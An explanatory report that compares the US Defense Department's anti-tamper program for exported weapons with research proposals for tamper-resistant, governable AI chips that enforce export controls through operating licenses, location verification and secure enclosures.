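# Pentagon anti-tamper protection as a model for secure, governable AI chips

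## How the Pentagon protects technology in exported weapons

The US Department of Defense builds anti-tamper protection into its weapons so that a foreign owner or captor cannot easily extract or alter the critical technology inside. This has been department policy since 1999. Since 2024, policy researchers have proposed that AI chips, the data center processors that train and run AI models, should resist tampering in a similar way, so that US export controls can still be enforced after a sale. The public record of the military program includes a directive, a manual for arms sales and two reviews by congressional auditors.

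An adversary who gets hold of a weapon can copy it or study it to build a defense against it. This problem predates the Pentagon's anti-tamper policy, and *The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) gives two examples. In 1915 the aircraft designer Anthony Fokker devised a gear that let a machine gun fire between the blades of a turning propeller, and German pilots took control of the air. Then one of them got lost in bad weather, the French captured him and his aircraft, and the Allies copied the gear and improved on it. In the 1950s the Soviet Union acquired the technology of the American AIM-9 air-to-air missile and built a copy, which NATO called the AA-2 Atoll.

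The war with Iran is a recent case. The US Air Force lost an F-15E fighter in combat on April 3, 2026, according to Business Standard's *Iran may have used cheap drones to target US F-15 fighter jet* (2026). In August, Iranian state media posted images of the remains of an F-15E, several drones and what looked like the engines of an MC-130J special operations aircraft, according to CNN's *Iran displays wreckage of downed US and Israeli aircraft* (Lendon and Yee, 2026). In November, Press TV's *Iran reverse-engineering captured US military equipment* (2026) reported a claim by an adviser to the Revolutionary Guards' aerospace force that Iranian experts are working on captured American equipment. Press TV is a state broadcaster, so its report is weak evidence that this work is under way, but Iran clearly has the opportunity to do it.

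### What anti-tamper means

The Department of Defense's *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), usually cited as Directive 5200.47E, contains the department's current rules. It defines anti-tamper as systems engineering "intended to prevent or delay exploitation" of critical program information in US defense systems, both in the versions that American forces use and in those for export. The harms it lists are an enemy developing countermeasures, the technology passing to someone who should not have it, and someone altering the system. However, *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, states that the techniques "will not prevent exploitation" and serve to slow or discourage it.

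Despite its name, much critical program information is hardware. The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015), or Instruction 5200.39, defines it as the elements of a US capability that give American forces a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine US military preeminence. These elements can include software algorithms and particular pieces of hardware in the weapon or in its training and maintenance equipment.

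Protection against tampering comes in three broad kinds. Tamper-resistant parts are hard to open or alter without great expense or damage. Huber and Scott mention thin opaque coatings on semiconductor wafers, which make it difficult to extract or dissect a chip without wrecking it. Tamper-evident parts show signs of tampering that an inspector can find later, such as a broken seal. This is useful on an ally's air base, where American inspectors may return, but nearly useless for a missile that lands in enemy territory. Tamper-responsive parts detect an intrusion and react to it, for example by erasing the keys that unlock their software or by disabling themselves. The directive does not use these terms, but its stated aim to "deter, impede, detect, and respond to" exploitation covers all three.

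Huber and Scott point out that reactive protection, such as an explosive charge under the lid, also makes it difficult for a repair depot to open the box. They concede that no technique is foolproof and recommend layering several. Designers aim to delay an attacker for as long as the secret matters. For encryption, Huber and Scott cite 1997 figures that put the time to break a 56-bit key at 35 hours, a 64-bit key at a year and an 80-bit key at 70,000 years, since every added bit doubles the number of keys to try. Faster computers have made those times obsolete.

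### From memorandums to a directive

In a February 1999 memorandum, Jacques Gansler, then the Pentagon's acquisition chief, ordered a team to draft an anti-tamper policy and told the services to find out how much protection their weapon programs already had. A second memorandum, in January 2001, made the Air Force the "executive agent", the office that runs the program for the whole department. Both memoranda stayed in force until September 4, 2015, when Directive 5200.47E replaced them.

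The directive has changed little since. Its latest amendment, Change 3 of December 22, 2020, moved responsibility for the document to the under secretary for research and engineering without changing its substance. *Critical Program Information Identification* (Woods, 2022), a Pentagon briefing to an industry conference, announced an update meant to clarify who handles hands-on attacks on equipment outside US control. It also proposed the term "technology advantage elements" for the parts of a weapon that face such attacks. No revision had appeared by August 2026, when *DoW Issuances*, the official list from the renamed Department of War, still showed the 2015 text with the 2020 change.

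### The procedure, worked through for a radar

Suppose the United States wants to sell an ally a fighter aircraft with an advanced radar. A processor board inside the radar runs software that distinguishes real targets from enemy jamming. This example is invented, but it follows the steps the Defense Department uses to protect technology in exported weapons.

The program office first identifies the radar's critical program information. It breaks the radar down into the smallest parts it can and determines which of them give US forces an advantage that other countries lack. The Defense Acquisition University, which trains the department's acquisition staff, excludes unmodified commercial products and operational data such as waypoints in its guide *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*. The office therefore leaves out the board's off-the-shelf memory, but it includes the anti-jamming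 algorithm and the custom chip that runs it.

The office also searches a secret database for similar items in other programs. Under what officials call "horizontal" protection, the same technology should get equivalent protection in every program that uses it, because an adversary needs only the least protected copy. If the algorithm came from an older aircraft, the office cannot simply adopt the older program's assessment. It must assess the new aircraft's exposure and reconsider how much harm a compromise would do. The finished list needs approval from the program manager and then from the milestone decision authority, the official who decides whether a program moves to its next phase.

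The next step is to weigh the risk. In the Department of Defense instruction, the consequence of compromise covers the military advantage the United States would lose and the time and resources it would need to regain it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary will obtain the item. DAU adds threat, meaning foreign interest in the technology and skill at getting it, which the Defense Intelligence Agency assesses. For the radar, the consequence is high because a rival who read the algorithm could design jamming to defeat it on every aircraft that carries it, including American ones, and a replacement might take years. Exposure is also high, and would be even without a foreign buyer, because programs are to assume export-level exposure, the highest level, by default.

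The office then chooses the protection, an ordinary engineering trade-off among cost, the weight of evidence about the threat, reliability, ease of repair and time. Huber and Scott give the example of a program with a $50 million development budget, where $10 million of protection buys five years of secrecy. A manager may well doubt that the extra 20 percent is worth it. The same $10 million is easier to justify in a larger program that gets ten years of secrecy from it. Huber and Scott also doubt the value of heavily protecting a custom chip that commercial products will overtake in three to five years. In the radar example, the designers might encrypt the algorithm, coat the chip and fit a sensor that erases the decryption key when someone opens the housing. The National Security Agency (NSA) recommends technologies and tools, and confirms that the cryptography is strong enough for the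 required level of anti-tamper protection.

All this goes into the anti-tamper plan, an appendix to the wider plan for protecting the program. The anti-tamper plan lists the critical items and the level of protection each needs, describes the chosen solution and explains how evaluators will test it. If the protection relies on cryptographic keys, the plan also covers how they are managed. For the radar, the plan would state who may load a new key after a legitimate repair, when a key-erasing sensor causes the most trouble. The Air Force assesses the plan and advises the milestone decision authority in writing on whether it is adequate. In a normal development program, the Air Force approves the final version before the critical design review, when engineers settle the detailed design.

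Evaluators from outside the radar program then check the finished protection against the requirements. In the example, they might open sample boards to see whether the sensor erases the key before they can read it. The Department of Defense directive makes the military services and defense agencies responsible for these evaluations, under Air Force guidelines, so the evaluators are not independent of the department.

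The last check comes before export, when the Air Force must confirm that the radar meets its anti-tamper requirements. It does so in coordination with the under secretary for policy, whose office is the department's focal point for export controls. *Technology Transfer and Disclosure*, a chapter of the security assistance manual from the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which administers government-to-government arms sales, sets the timetable. Officials may not offer the sale until the Air Force's anti-tamper office has approved the radar's anti-tamper plan in writing. If the radar has no approved plan, the program office must submit one at least 60 days before the intended offer. Testing must end 60 days before the hardware ships, and the hardware cannot ship without a final written concurrence that the tests were satisfactory.

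Programs are supposed to keep reassessing what they protect, and Woods lists events that should prompt a reassessment, such as a known compromise or commercial technology catching up. If civilian radar processors came to match the one in the example, officials could remove its critical label and stop paying to protect it.

### Protection as a condition of sale

Anti-tamper protection is also meant to enable sales, although an unfinished plan or a failed test will stop one. The Department of Defense directive sets a policy of supporting the transfer of certain weapons to foreign governments while using anti-tamper protection to preserve the investment in their technology. Without a way to guard the radar's algorithm, officials could only refuse the sale, remove the algorithm from the export version or accept the risk of losing it.

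Huber and Scott report that programs which had already adopted such techniques found it easier to get permission to sell abroad. They add that programs have an economic motive to export, because foreign orders increase production and lower the price of each unit. In the 2004 review, one program was adding protection as a condition of export, and two others intended to add it only if the government approved their systems for export.

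The manual tells buyers that the US government reserves the right to put anti-tamper technology into any weapon it offers that contains critical program information. It also requires the sales offer to include the cost of keeping that protection working. DSCA's *Anti-Tamper Policy Compliance*, which set the standard note to buyers in 2005, assures them that the protection will not affect operations, maintenance or logistics if they follow the system's technical documentation. That assurance does not cover a buyer that opens a sealed unit against the instructions. The details of the protection stay secret because knowing which technique guards a part helps an attacker get past it.

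### What the auditors found

For its 2004 review, GAO interviewed officials from 17 weapon programs and studied six of the programs in depth. Program managers differed on what counted as critical. One listed 400 critical technologies, which an intelligence agency cut to about 50. Another listed an entire system as a single critical technology, which the agency split into about 15. Two services used the same technology, but at first only one protected it. One manager thought protection was unnecessary because none of the program's critical technologies were classified, although the policy also covers unclassified ones. That program's office estimated that 30 of its systems had been lost in military operations.

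Protection was also expensive, in part because it came late. Most programs had no separate funding for it, and many first tried to add it when the design was well advanced. One office estimated that it raised total unit cost by $31 million, or 10 percent. Another needed an additional $56 million, also 10 percent, and was waiting for the money before it began. A third signed a $12.5 million contract change after rejecting some techniques in its contractor's $35 million proposal, and still reported that anti-tamper work contributed to a six-month delay. A fourth expected to spend $87 million on protecting two technologies, half of it on testing. These figures are rough, since they came from the offices that had to fund the work and the department had collected no systematic cost data to check them against.

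Some techniques failed at first or arrived late. In one program, a generic protective coating made the system malfunction. The office turned to a national laboratory, but its fix melted key components. The contractor then solved the problem with a new coating. Another program needed a technique to protect miniaturized parts, but its expected completion was delayed from 2002 to 2006. The program got permission to have US personnel guard the equipment abroad in a locked room instead, which defense officials considered less reliable.

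Four years later, GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2008) found much the same confusion. The auditors interviewed 14 program offices, including seven that no one in the anti-tamper program had identified as using or considering protection. Since 2004 the department had added a website, an online course and a guidebook, but it had still issued no formal directive or instruction on how to carry out the policy. The services also defined "critical program information" differently. The Army counted only state-of-the-art technologies. The Navy used the term for software and called hardware "critical technologies", while the executive agent's definition included all critical technologies. Intelligence reports on foreign reverse-engineering skills sometimes contradicted one another. Of five programs with experience in choosing protection, four had trouble judging how much was enough.

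The Pentagon rejected the recommendation for departmentwide direction, saying that a revision already in progress would provide it. GAO later closed the recommendation as implemented, partly because of an unfinished manual that the department expected to complete in October 2013. The department issued the directive two years after that date.

Neither review measured whether the protection works. In 2008 GAO stated that it had not evaluated whether programs had sufficient protection. The department largely classifies the techniques and test results, so the public record covers how officials ran the program and doesn't show how long a skilled attacker would need to open a protected radar. The government itself also seems to have measured little. In 2004 GAO asked the department to keep evaluating how effective its generic techniques were. The department paid for one study, which GAO called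 a one-time snapshot, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

There have been few public evaluations since. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *DoD Efforts to Protect Critical Program Information* (2010) covered a single Army communications network. A GAO summary archived in December 2020 still listed anti-tamper among the programs that needed more work. In 2022, Woods relayed complaints from the defense industry that several definitions of critical program information were in use at once and that identification was often not "accurate, consistent, or repeatable". Auditors had found similar problems in 2004. Contractors also worried that the department was spending money to protect old technology that no longer gave anyone an advantage.

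## What a governable AI chip would do

When the United States sells a fighter aircraft to an allied government, American officials know where to find the buyer, but they soon lose track of AI chips, which go to companies, often through resellers. The export controls that have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 apply at the point of sale. An exporter checks the buyer against the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of blacklisted organizations, and applies for a license where the rules require one. Once the chips have shipped, neither the exporter nor the department can reliably find out who holds them, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). CNAS is a Washington think tank that has published several of the main proposals for governable chips.

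A smuggler can get around the Entity List with a shell company, which costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. Investigators may need years to expose it. CNAS describes a smuggler who used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers what appears to be the same case. The order was worth $120 million, enough to trigger a mandatory inspection by Nvidia, the chips' designer, but the inspection did not stop the smuggler.

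### How many chips get through

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that smugglers moved chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s to China through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The H100 is a data center chip that serves as a common unit for adding up faster and slower chips. The central estimate would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

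Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, from reported diversions and from sales in China. Indictments and press reports allege the diversion of nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted that figure for false or exaggerated allegations, scaled it up for undetected cases, and got a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of Chinese gray-market vendors by their likely sales and got 700,000. The weak point of the first estimate is the detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch AI assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of diversion is detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without other adjustments, 300,000 detected chips would imply a total of 375,000 at the high rate and 3 million at the low one.

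CNAS (2025) had earlier estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. Its evidence included 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The two estimates roughly agree for 2024, but Epoch AI reused part of the CNAS model, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

Even the manufacturer can have trouble finding its chips. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 (Grunewald, 2026, *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*). When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all the chips after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed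 denies smuggling any. The audit depended on people going from building to building to count chips.

Megaspeed also rented chips in Southeast Asia to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. This is generally legal as long as neither the owner of the chips nor its parent company is headquartered in China. Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified direct acquisition by Chinese universities and research institutions as another likely route. A chip that reports its location would help against smuggling but do little about rental, because rented chips are in the location listed on their export paperwork.

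### The CNAS design

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a January 2024 CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposes moving enforcement into the hardware through "on-chip governance mechanisms", which later papers mostly call hardware-enabled mechanisms. Its example design centers on a security module, a small dedicated processor that can stop the rest of the chip from working. Every high-performance data center AI chip would carry one.

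Suppose an exporter has sold a chip to a data center in Jakarta. When the operator switches it on, the module first checks the firmware, the low-level software that runs the hardware. The manufacturer signs each release with a private key that only it holds, and the module checks the signature with a matching public key. If anyone has altered the firmware, the check fails and the module rejects it. The module also rejects genuine but outdated firmware, which may contain a known flaw.

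Next the module checks for an operating license, a digital permission for that particular chip. The manufacturer or a regulator renews this license periodically, and it is separate from the export license that the government grants to the seller. The module blocks the chip from running unless the firmware is valid and the operating license is current.

Remote attestation lets an outside party check what the chip is running. The chip signs a statement of its firmware and software, and the verifier checks the signature and compares the statement with a list of approved versions. The statement comes from a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the operator's own software cannot read or alter. With the right software, the same method could support claims about a workload, such as how much computation a training run used, without the operator handing over the model or the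 data.

Firmware updates are compulsory. If researchers find a vulnerability, the manufacturer issues a patch and the module stops accepting the old version. A chip cut off from the internet would not receive the patch, but it would eventually need a new operating license, and the issuer could require the patch for renewal. The length of the license therefore limits how long an owner can exploit a known flaw. A firmware update may not be able to repair a flaw in the module's fixed circuitry.

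Much of this is already in commercial use. Apple uses similar mechanisms to keep unauthorized applications off iPhones, and Google uses remote attestation to check that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. Nvidia's H100 has firmware verification, protection against reverting to older firmware, and a trusted execution environment. However, CNAS's December 2024 working paper notes that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the threats the H100 protects against. A company that has smuggled a chip can attempt such attacks in a laboratory for as long as it likes.

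The design would also give the license issuer considerable power over foreign customers. CNAS argues that the design needs no secret monitoring or back doors. The working paper adds that licensing does not imply a remote shutdown at will, and it does not advocate one. An issuer could still get much the same result by declining to renew a license and letting it run out. One safeguard in the working paper is to require several parties, including governments and companies, to agree before a license can be created.

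### Checking where a chip is

Location verification works by timing how long a signal takes to travel. A server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, typically a random number. The chip signs it with its own unique private key and sends it back, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond. A 30-millisecond round trip allows at most 15 milliseconds each way on average, so the chip must be within 3,000 km of the server. Because detours and congestion can only make the chip look farther away, a slow reply is inconclusive, but a fast one can prove that the chip is not in China.

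CNAS gives the example of a server in Australia checking the location of chips sold to Indonesia. A server in Darwin would be about 2,700 km from a chip in Jakarta and about 4,100 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province. A reply within 41 milliseconds rules out Hainan. The trip to Jakarta and back takes 27 milliseconds in a perfectly straight fiber, which leaves 14 milliseconds for bends in the cable, network delays and the chip's processing. That is tight for a real internet route, so a regulator would want several servers, some of them closer.

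Radio signals also travel faster than signals in fiber, at about 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a suitable radio link could answer within 30 milliseconds from up to 4,500 km away, a range that includes Hainan. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a report based on a workshop of hardware security, machine learning and policy researchers, warns that satellite connections or private cables could make a chip appear closer than it is, and suggests taking many measurements from many servers. It treats slow answers as a smaller problem, since a regulator could assume that any chip that cannot show it is outside a restricted area is inside one. That policy would wrongly flag honest customers with poor connections, and the report lists how to limit false alarms as an open question.

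The method is cheap by the standards of chip design. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, estimated that a software-only version would take less than $1 million to set up, according to CNAS. The method also reveals only a maximum distance to the server, and nothing about what the chip is doing.

All of this depends on the private key staying inside the chip. If the owner in Jakarta can read the key and copy it to another device that runs the same protocol, that device can answer every challenge from Jakarta, with a valid signature and the right timing, while the real chip goes to Shenzhen. Forwarding the challenges to Shenzhen would work less well, because the round trip would delay each answer. A smuggler's best option is therefore to attack the hardware that stores the key.

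In a variant of the scheme, the chip does the timing itself and slows down if it cannot show that it is outside a restricted area. No official would have to act, but the owner would have a reason to tamper with the chip's clock as well as its key. CNAS concludes that this variant would need much stronger hardware security.

### Licenses that run out

Officials can use location verification to learn that a chip has gone missing, but the chip keeps working. An operating license addresses this by expiring. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US government, proposed such a scheme in a January 2024 working paper. As O'Gara and colleagues summarize it, the scheme has three components: a license that authorizes a certain amount of work, a meter that tracks how much of that work the chip has done, and a mechanism that stops or slows the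 chip when the allowance is used up.

An H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI training. Running at full speed for 30 days (about 2.6 million seconds), a chip that fast would perform 2.6 × 10²¹ operations. A license capped at that amount would last a month of continuous use, or two months at half speed. If the owner smuggled the chip into China on the first day, it could perform at most the operations left on that license.

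Caps also limit what an owner can do with many chips together. The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. A run of that size would use up about 38,600 of these monthly licenses. With 5,000 chips, it would take nearly eight months at full speed, which real training runs do not reach, and the owner would have to renew its licenses repeatedly. The totals would not show whether the chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions with an old one.

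The meter could measure quantities such as arithmetic operations, energy use, data moved to memory and elapsed time. James Petrie, who worked out a detailed licensing design in 2024, favors clock cycles, the regular ticks that pace a chip's work, because they are easy to count and hard to falsify. Nvidia's chips already record many of these quantities. O'Gara and colleagues see an advantage in measuring more than one, since an owner who falsified one measurement would have to falsify the others to match.

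Cryptography prevents the simpler kinds of cheating. An owner cannot forge a license without the issuer's private key. Each license carries a higher number than the last, and the chip rejects old numbers, so the owner cannot use a license twice. Each license also names the chip it is for, so the owner cannot use it on multiple chips.

These defenses work only if the chip itself is intact. An owner who can alter the chip can make the meter undercount or the security module ignore an expired license. Replacing the issuer's public key may even be enough to make the chip accept licenses that the owner has signed. The hardware must therefore prevent anyone from changing the public key, which is not secret, and must hide the private key used for location checks. A governable chip thus needs protection against both alteration and extraction, the two dangers that the Pentagon's directive covers in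 weapons.

How much an attacker gains from breaking a single chip depends on the mechanism. Licensing would force a smuggler to defeat the protection on every chip. CNAS also proposes limiting how many chips can exchange data at high speed, so that buyers could use them for ordinary work but not combine enough of them to train a leading AI model. A few altered chips might be enough to defeat this limit, because they could pass data between clusters that are supposed to be separate, as O'Gara and colleagues point out. An attack too expensive to repeat on 50,000 chips could be worthwhile if it only had to succeed on a handful.

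### Three kinds of owner

Aarne, Fist and Withers call anyone who tries to get around a mechanism an adversary, from a hostile state to a company evading a rule. They describe three settings, which differ in how much the adversary will spend and how much it fears discovery. Their plan for introducing the technology in stages roughly indicates the protection each setting needs.

In a minimally adversarial setting, the chip's owner will spend little on an attack and badly wants to avoid being caught. An established cloud company with American customers might be such an owner. Protection against software attacks may be enough, since such a company is unlikely to drill into chips. The first stage of the CNAS plan is a basic operating license, delivered to exported chips as a firmware update. CNAS would also use it in countries where the risk of diversion is high, but only as an extra precaution.

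A covertly adversarial owner will spend substantial sums on tampering as long as nobody finds out. Tamper-evident hardware is useful against such an owner, who has to expect the next inspector to notice any tampering. Officials would need to know who owns each chip and have the right to inspect it, and CNAS accepts that its mechanisms would need ownership tracking and some inspections. Inspectors cannot examine the seal on a chip they cannot find, but a chip that stopped responding to location checks would at least show up as missing.

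An openly adversarial owner, such as a Chinese laboratory with state support and a rack of smuggled chips, would spend heavily on an attack and would not care whether the tampering is discovered. A seal that reveals tampering would no more deter this owner than it would an enemy who recovers a missile, so the chip has to withstand the attack or disable itself. CNAS calls this goal "tamper-proofing" and leaves it to later generations of chips.

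A smuggled chip may first sit in a Malaysian data center, where tamper-evident hardware and location checks can put pressure on the front company that bought it, because the company has to appear legitimate. Once the chip reaches China, only protection that works without inspectors helps. The chips that matter most to export enforcement therefore need the kind of protection that is hardest to achieve, although the easier kinds may reduce how many chips reach China.

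### What the proposals take from the military

The chip proposals clearly resemble the Pentagon's program but contain few claims of having borrowed from it directly. Aarne, Fist and Withers do not mention the anti-tamper program in the summary of their report. They list the Defense Department as one of several agencies that should lend expertise to a working group under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency. They suggest turning to academic and commercial hardware security laboratories for tamper-proof enclosures. Their examples of mechanisms that already work are the iPhone, Google's data centers and a device that prevents cheating in video games.

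In the December 2024 working paper, Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri go a little further, writing that hardware-enabled mechanisms are "already widely used in defense products". They give sources for their commercial examples but none for this claim, and name no weapon or program. The claim is plausible, since key-erasing sensors and similar devices would fit their broad definition, but it is weak evidence that anyone has adapted a military design for AI chips. They recommend that the Defense Department's Microelectronics Commons, which helps turn laboratory work into prototypes, build early versions of the mechanisms. They cite NIST's standard for cryptographic hardware as a starting point for security standards.

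The National Security Agency, which advises the Pentagon on anti-tamper technology, was also behind the Clipper chip of the 1990s. The chip was supposed to make communications more secure, but it had a built-in back door that gave government officials access to private data. CNAS presents it as an example of what a hardware-enabled mechanism should not be.

Papers on governable AI chips also use the term "anti-tamper". O'Gara and colleagues call for "robust anti-tamper techniques", and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses tamper-evident and tamper-responsive chips under the heading "Anti-Tamper Hardware". Neither passage refers to the Pentagon's program, so the shared term does not establish a link to it.

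Anti-tamper protection is meant to keep a weapon's secrets without affecting normal use, whereas an operating license is meant to stop the chip from working when its owner breaks the rules. An owner who wants full computing power therefore has a reason to attack the protection even if they don't want to copy the chip's design. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* describes the evidence that tamper-proofing works in practice as limited, citing both the CNAS report and the RAND paper.

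## Protecting an AI chip from its owner

An operating license or a location check works only if the chip's owner cannot alter the circuits that carry it out. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes ways to prevent this. In its design, a small "guarantee processor", similar in role to the CNAS security module, monitors the accelerator and checks its work against agreed rules. A secure enclosure protects both the processor and the accelerator from physical tampering by the owner.

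A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if owners only have to show how they have used their chips and inspectors can examine the enclosure. Enforcing export controls inside China, where no American inspector will see the chip, requires a tamper-responsive enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker reaches the guarantee processor.

### Where to draw the boundary

The enclosure can surround a single chip, an accelerator board, a server tray or a whole rack. Manufacturers can add a chip-scale barrier early in the supply chain, and getting past it would probably take advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale, but engineers have to tailor the barrier to a particular chip. They could design a rack-sized enclosure sooner, but its larger surface has more room for flaws, and an attacker who opened it would reach dozens of chips at once.

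The need for repairs is another argument against large enclosures. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, which was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Hardware problems caused 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a hardware fault about every five weeks, though not every fault would require opening the rack. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the rack can keep working after a few failures. Spares would suit Nvidia's 72-chip racks, where chips communicate through central switches, better than Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routing of data.

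Cooling is harder because the heat has to get out without leaving a way in for a probe, and Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. A wall between the chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat well. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a 700-watt chip behind 2 cm of copper would run 42°C hotter than the outer surface, or at 62°C if that surface stayed at 20°C. The calculation is for solid copper, and a wall with embedded sensors would probably conduct heat less well. Alternatively, a sealed loop of liquid inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop at the wall. For air cooling, designers could use metal foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path for a tool.

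The boundary could even be the data center. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes tapping every data cable that enters or leaves and recording a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a separate facility check it. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. This approach avoids the problems of cooling and repairing sealed chips, but it requires the operator's permission to install the taps, which a smuggler would not give.

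### Seals, sensors and self-destruction

Seals and cameras are the simplest option. Nuclear inspectors already use both, and most data centers have cameras. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adapting these methods to AI chips would take 2 to 10 person-years, and that they could be deployed in one to three years. Seals cannot stop misuse as it happens, and attackers have reportedly defeated some Cold War-era seals. Technicians also need to be able to replace broken parts without giving the owner cover for tampering.

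A tamper-responsive enclosure has to detect an intrusion while it is happening. One method is to run a fine conducting mesh through the walls and continuously measure its resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills through it. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, abnormal voltages and sudden changes in temperature. A battery keeps the sensors running while the chip is in storage or in transit. Losing battery power must also trigger the tamper response, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down.

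These sensors will sometimes give false alarms, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that even rare ones could disrupt a cluster of thousands of chips. If each enclosure gave one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 16,000 chips would have more than four a day. An operator might tolerate that if each alarm erased a key that an authorized technician could reload. If each alarm destroyed the chip, the operator would lose about a tenth of the cluster in a year.

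The chip can also measure the electrical properties of its enclosure, which no other enclosure exactly shares, and compute a secret key from them. Engineers call this a physically unclonable function. Drilling through the enclosure changes the measurements, so the chip can no longer reproduce the key. This protection needs no battery, but computing the key may take seconds, while some attacks call for a response within milliseconds. Petrie and Aarne therefore suggest combining this method with active sensors.

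A chip that loses its key can no longer sign statements or decrypt stored data, but its arithmetic circuits still work. To keep the owner from using them, designers could encrypt something the chip needs to run, such as its firmware. But an attacker would need only one unencrypted copy of that firmware to revive every chip, and a single employee of the manufacturer could leak one.

The remaining option is to break the chip. Capacitors could send a damaging voltage through it, and manufacturers could add them to existing designs. Antifuses, which are tiny switches that close permanently, could disable circuits throughout the chip, but only if its designers built them in from the start. A more experimental idea is to coat the chip with nanothermite, a material that burns hot enough to destroy it. The coating could complicate manufacturing and create a safety hazard.

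### Thousands of license checks on one chip

An enclosure or a single security module concentrates the defense in one place. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the defense across the chip in thousands of small circuits called security blocks, each independently checking for a license. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or less than 0.5 percent of the 80 billion on an H100.

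When the chip is switched on, every block has a usage allowance of zero. Each block generates a random number, which the owner sends to the license issuer. The issuer signs a license for that number, and the block checks the signature with a public key built into its wiring. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls by one with every operation. At zero, the block stops doing its small part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or routing data. An old license won't work because the block generates a different random number each time.

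To use the chip without a license, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the working circuits beside them. Petrie's main goal is to stop a well-funded covert group from using more than 10,000 chips without authorization, and a more ambitious goal is to stop a state from doing so. Breaking into a few chips would not defeat either goal.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) doubts that 40,000 transistors leave enough room for defenses against voltage manipulation and against attacks that infer secrets from a circuit's power use. The voltage objection is serious. The power-use objection is weaker against Petrie's main design, which stores only a public key and so has no secret to leak. But some of the variants he suggests adding store secret keys, and the objection does apply to those.

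Having many blocks also does not protect against a flaw that they all share, or against theft of the issuer's private key. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several block designs on each chip and using different keys for different batches. He also acknowledges that faulty blocks could stop honest customers from using their chips.

### How well existing protection works

The best evidence that secure enclosures can work comes from cryptographic coprocessors, small devices that store keys for users such as banks. The US government certifies them under the FIPS 140 standard, which has four levels. Level 1 requires no special physical protection, level 2 requires evidence of tampering, level 3 adds detection and response, and level 4 requires a complete protective envelope. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at level 4, sold by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken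 any of them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model.

These devices give off far less heat than an AI chip and have simpler connections. O'Gara and colleagues note that engineers have not extensively tested existing protections on high-performance AI chips, and that much of the research concerns low-power devices such as smart cards. The electron microscopes and ion beams that attackers use are also getting cheaper.

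Even the certified devices may not stop a state attacker. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues were unsure whether states could defeat the best enclosures. By 2025, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, at an unknown cost per device. They also mention rumors of more advanced protection in private US government projects. The rumors may refer to military anti-tamper work, but they are little help in designing a chip.

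Current AI chips offer less protection. Nvidia does not claim that the H100 can withstand sophisticated physical attacks, and Ansari quotes RAND's finding that the chip's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia has since extended confidential computing, which shields data while the chip processes it, from single chips to whole racks. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts every link among 72 accelerators and 36 ordinary processors, according to VentureBeat. This encryption makes it harder to intercept data between chips, but the chips may still be vulnerable to physical attack by their owner.

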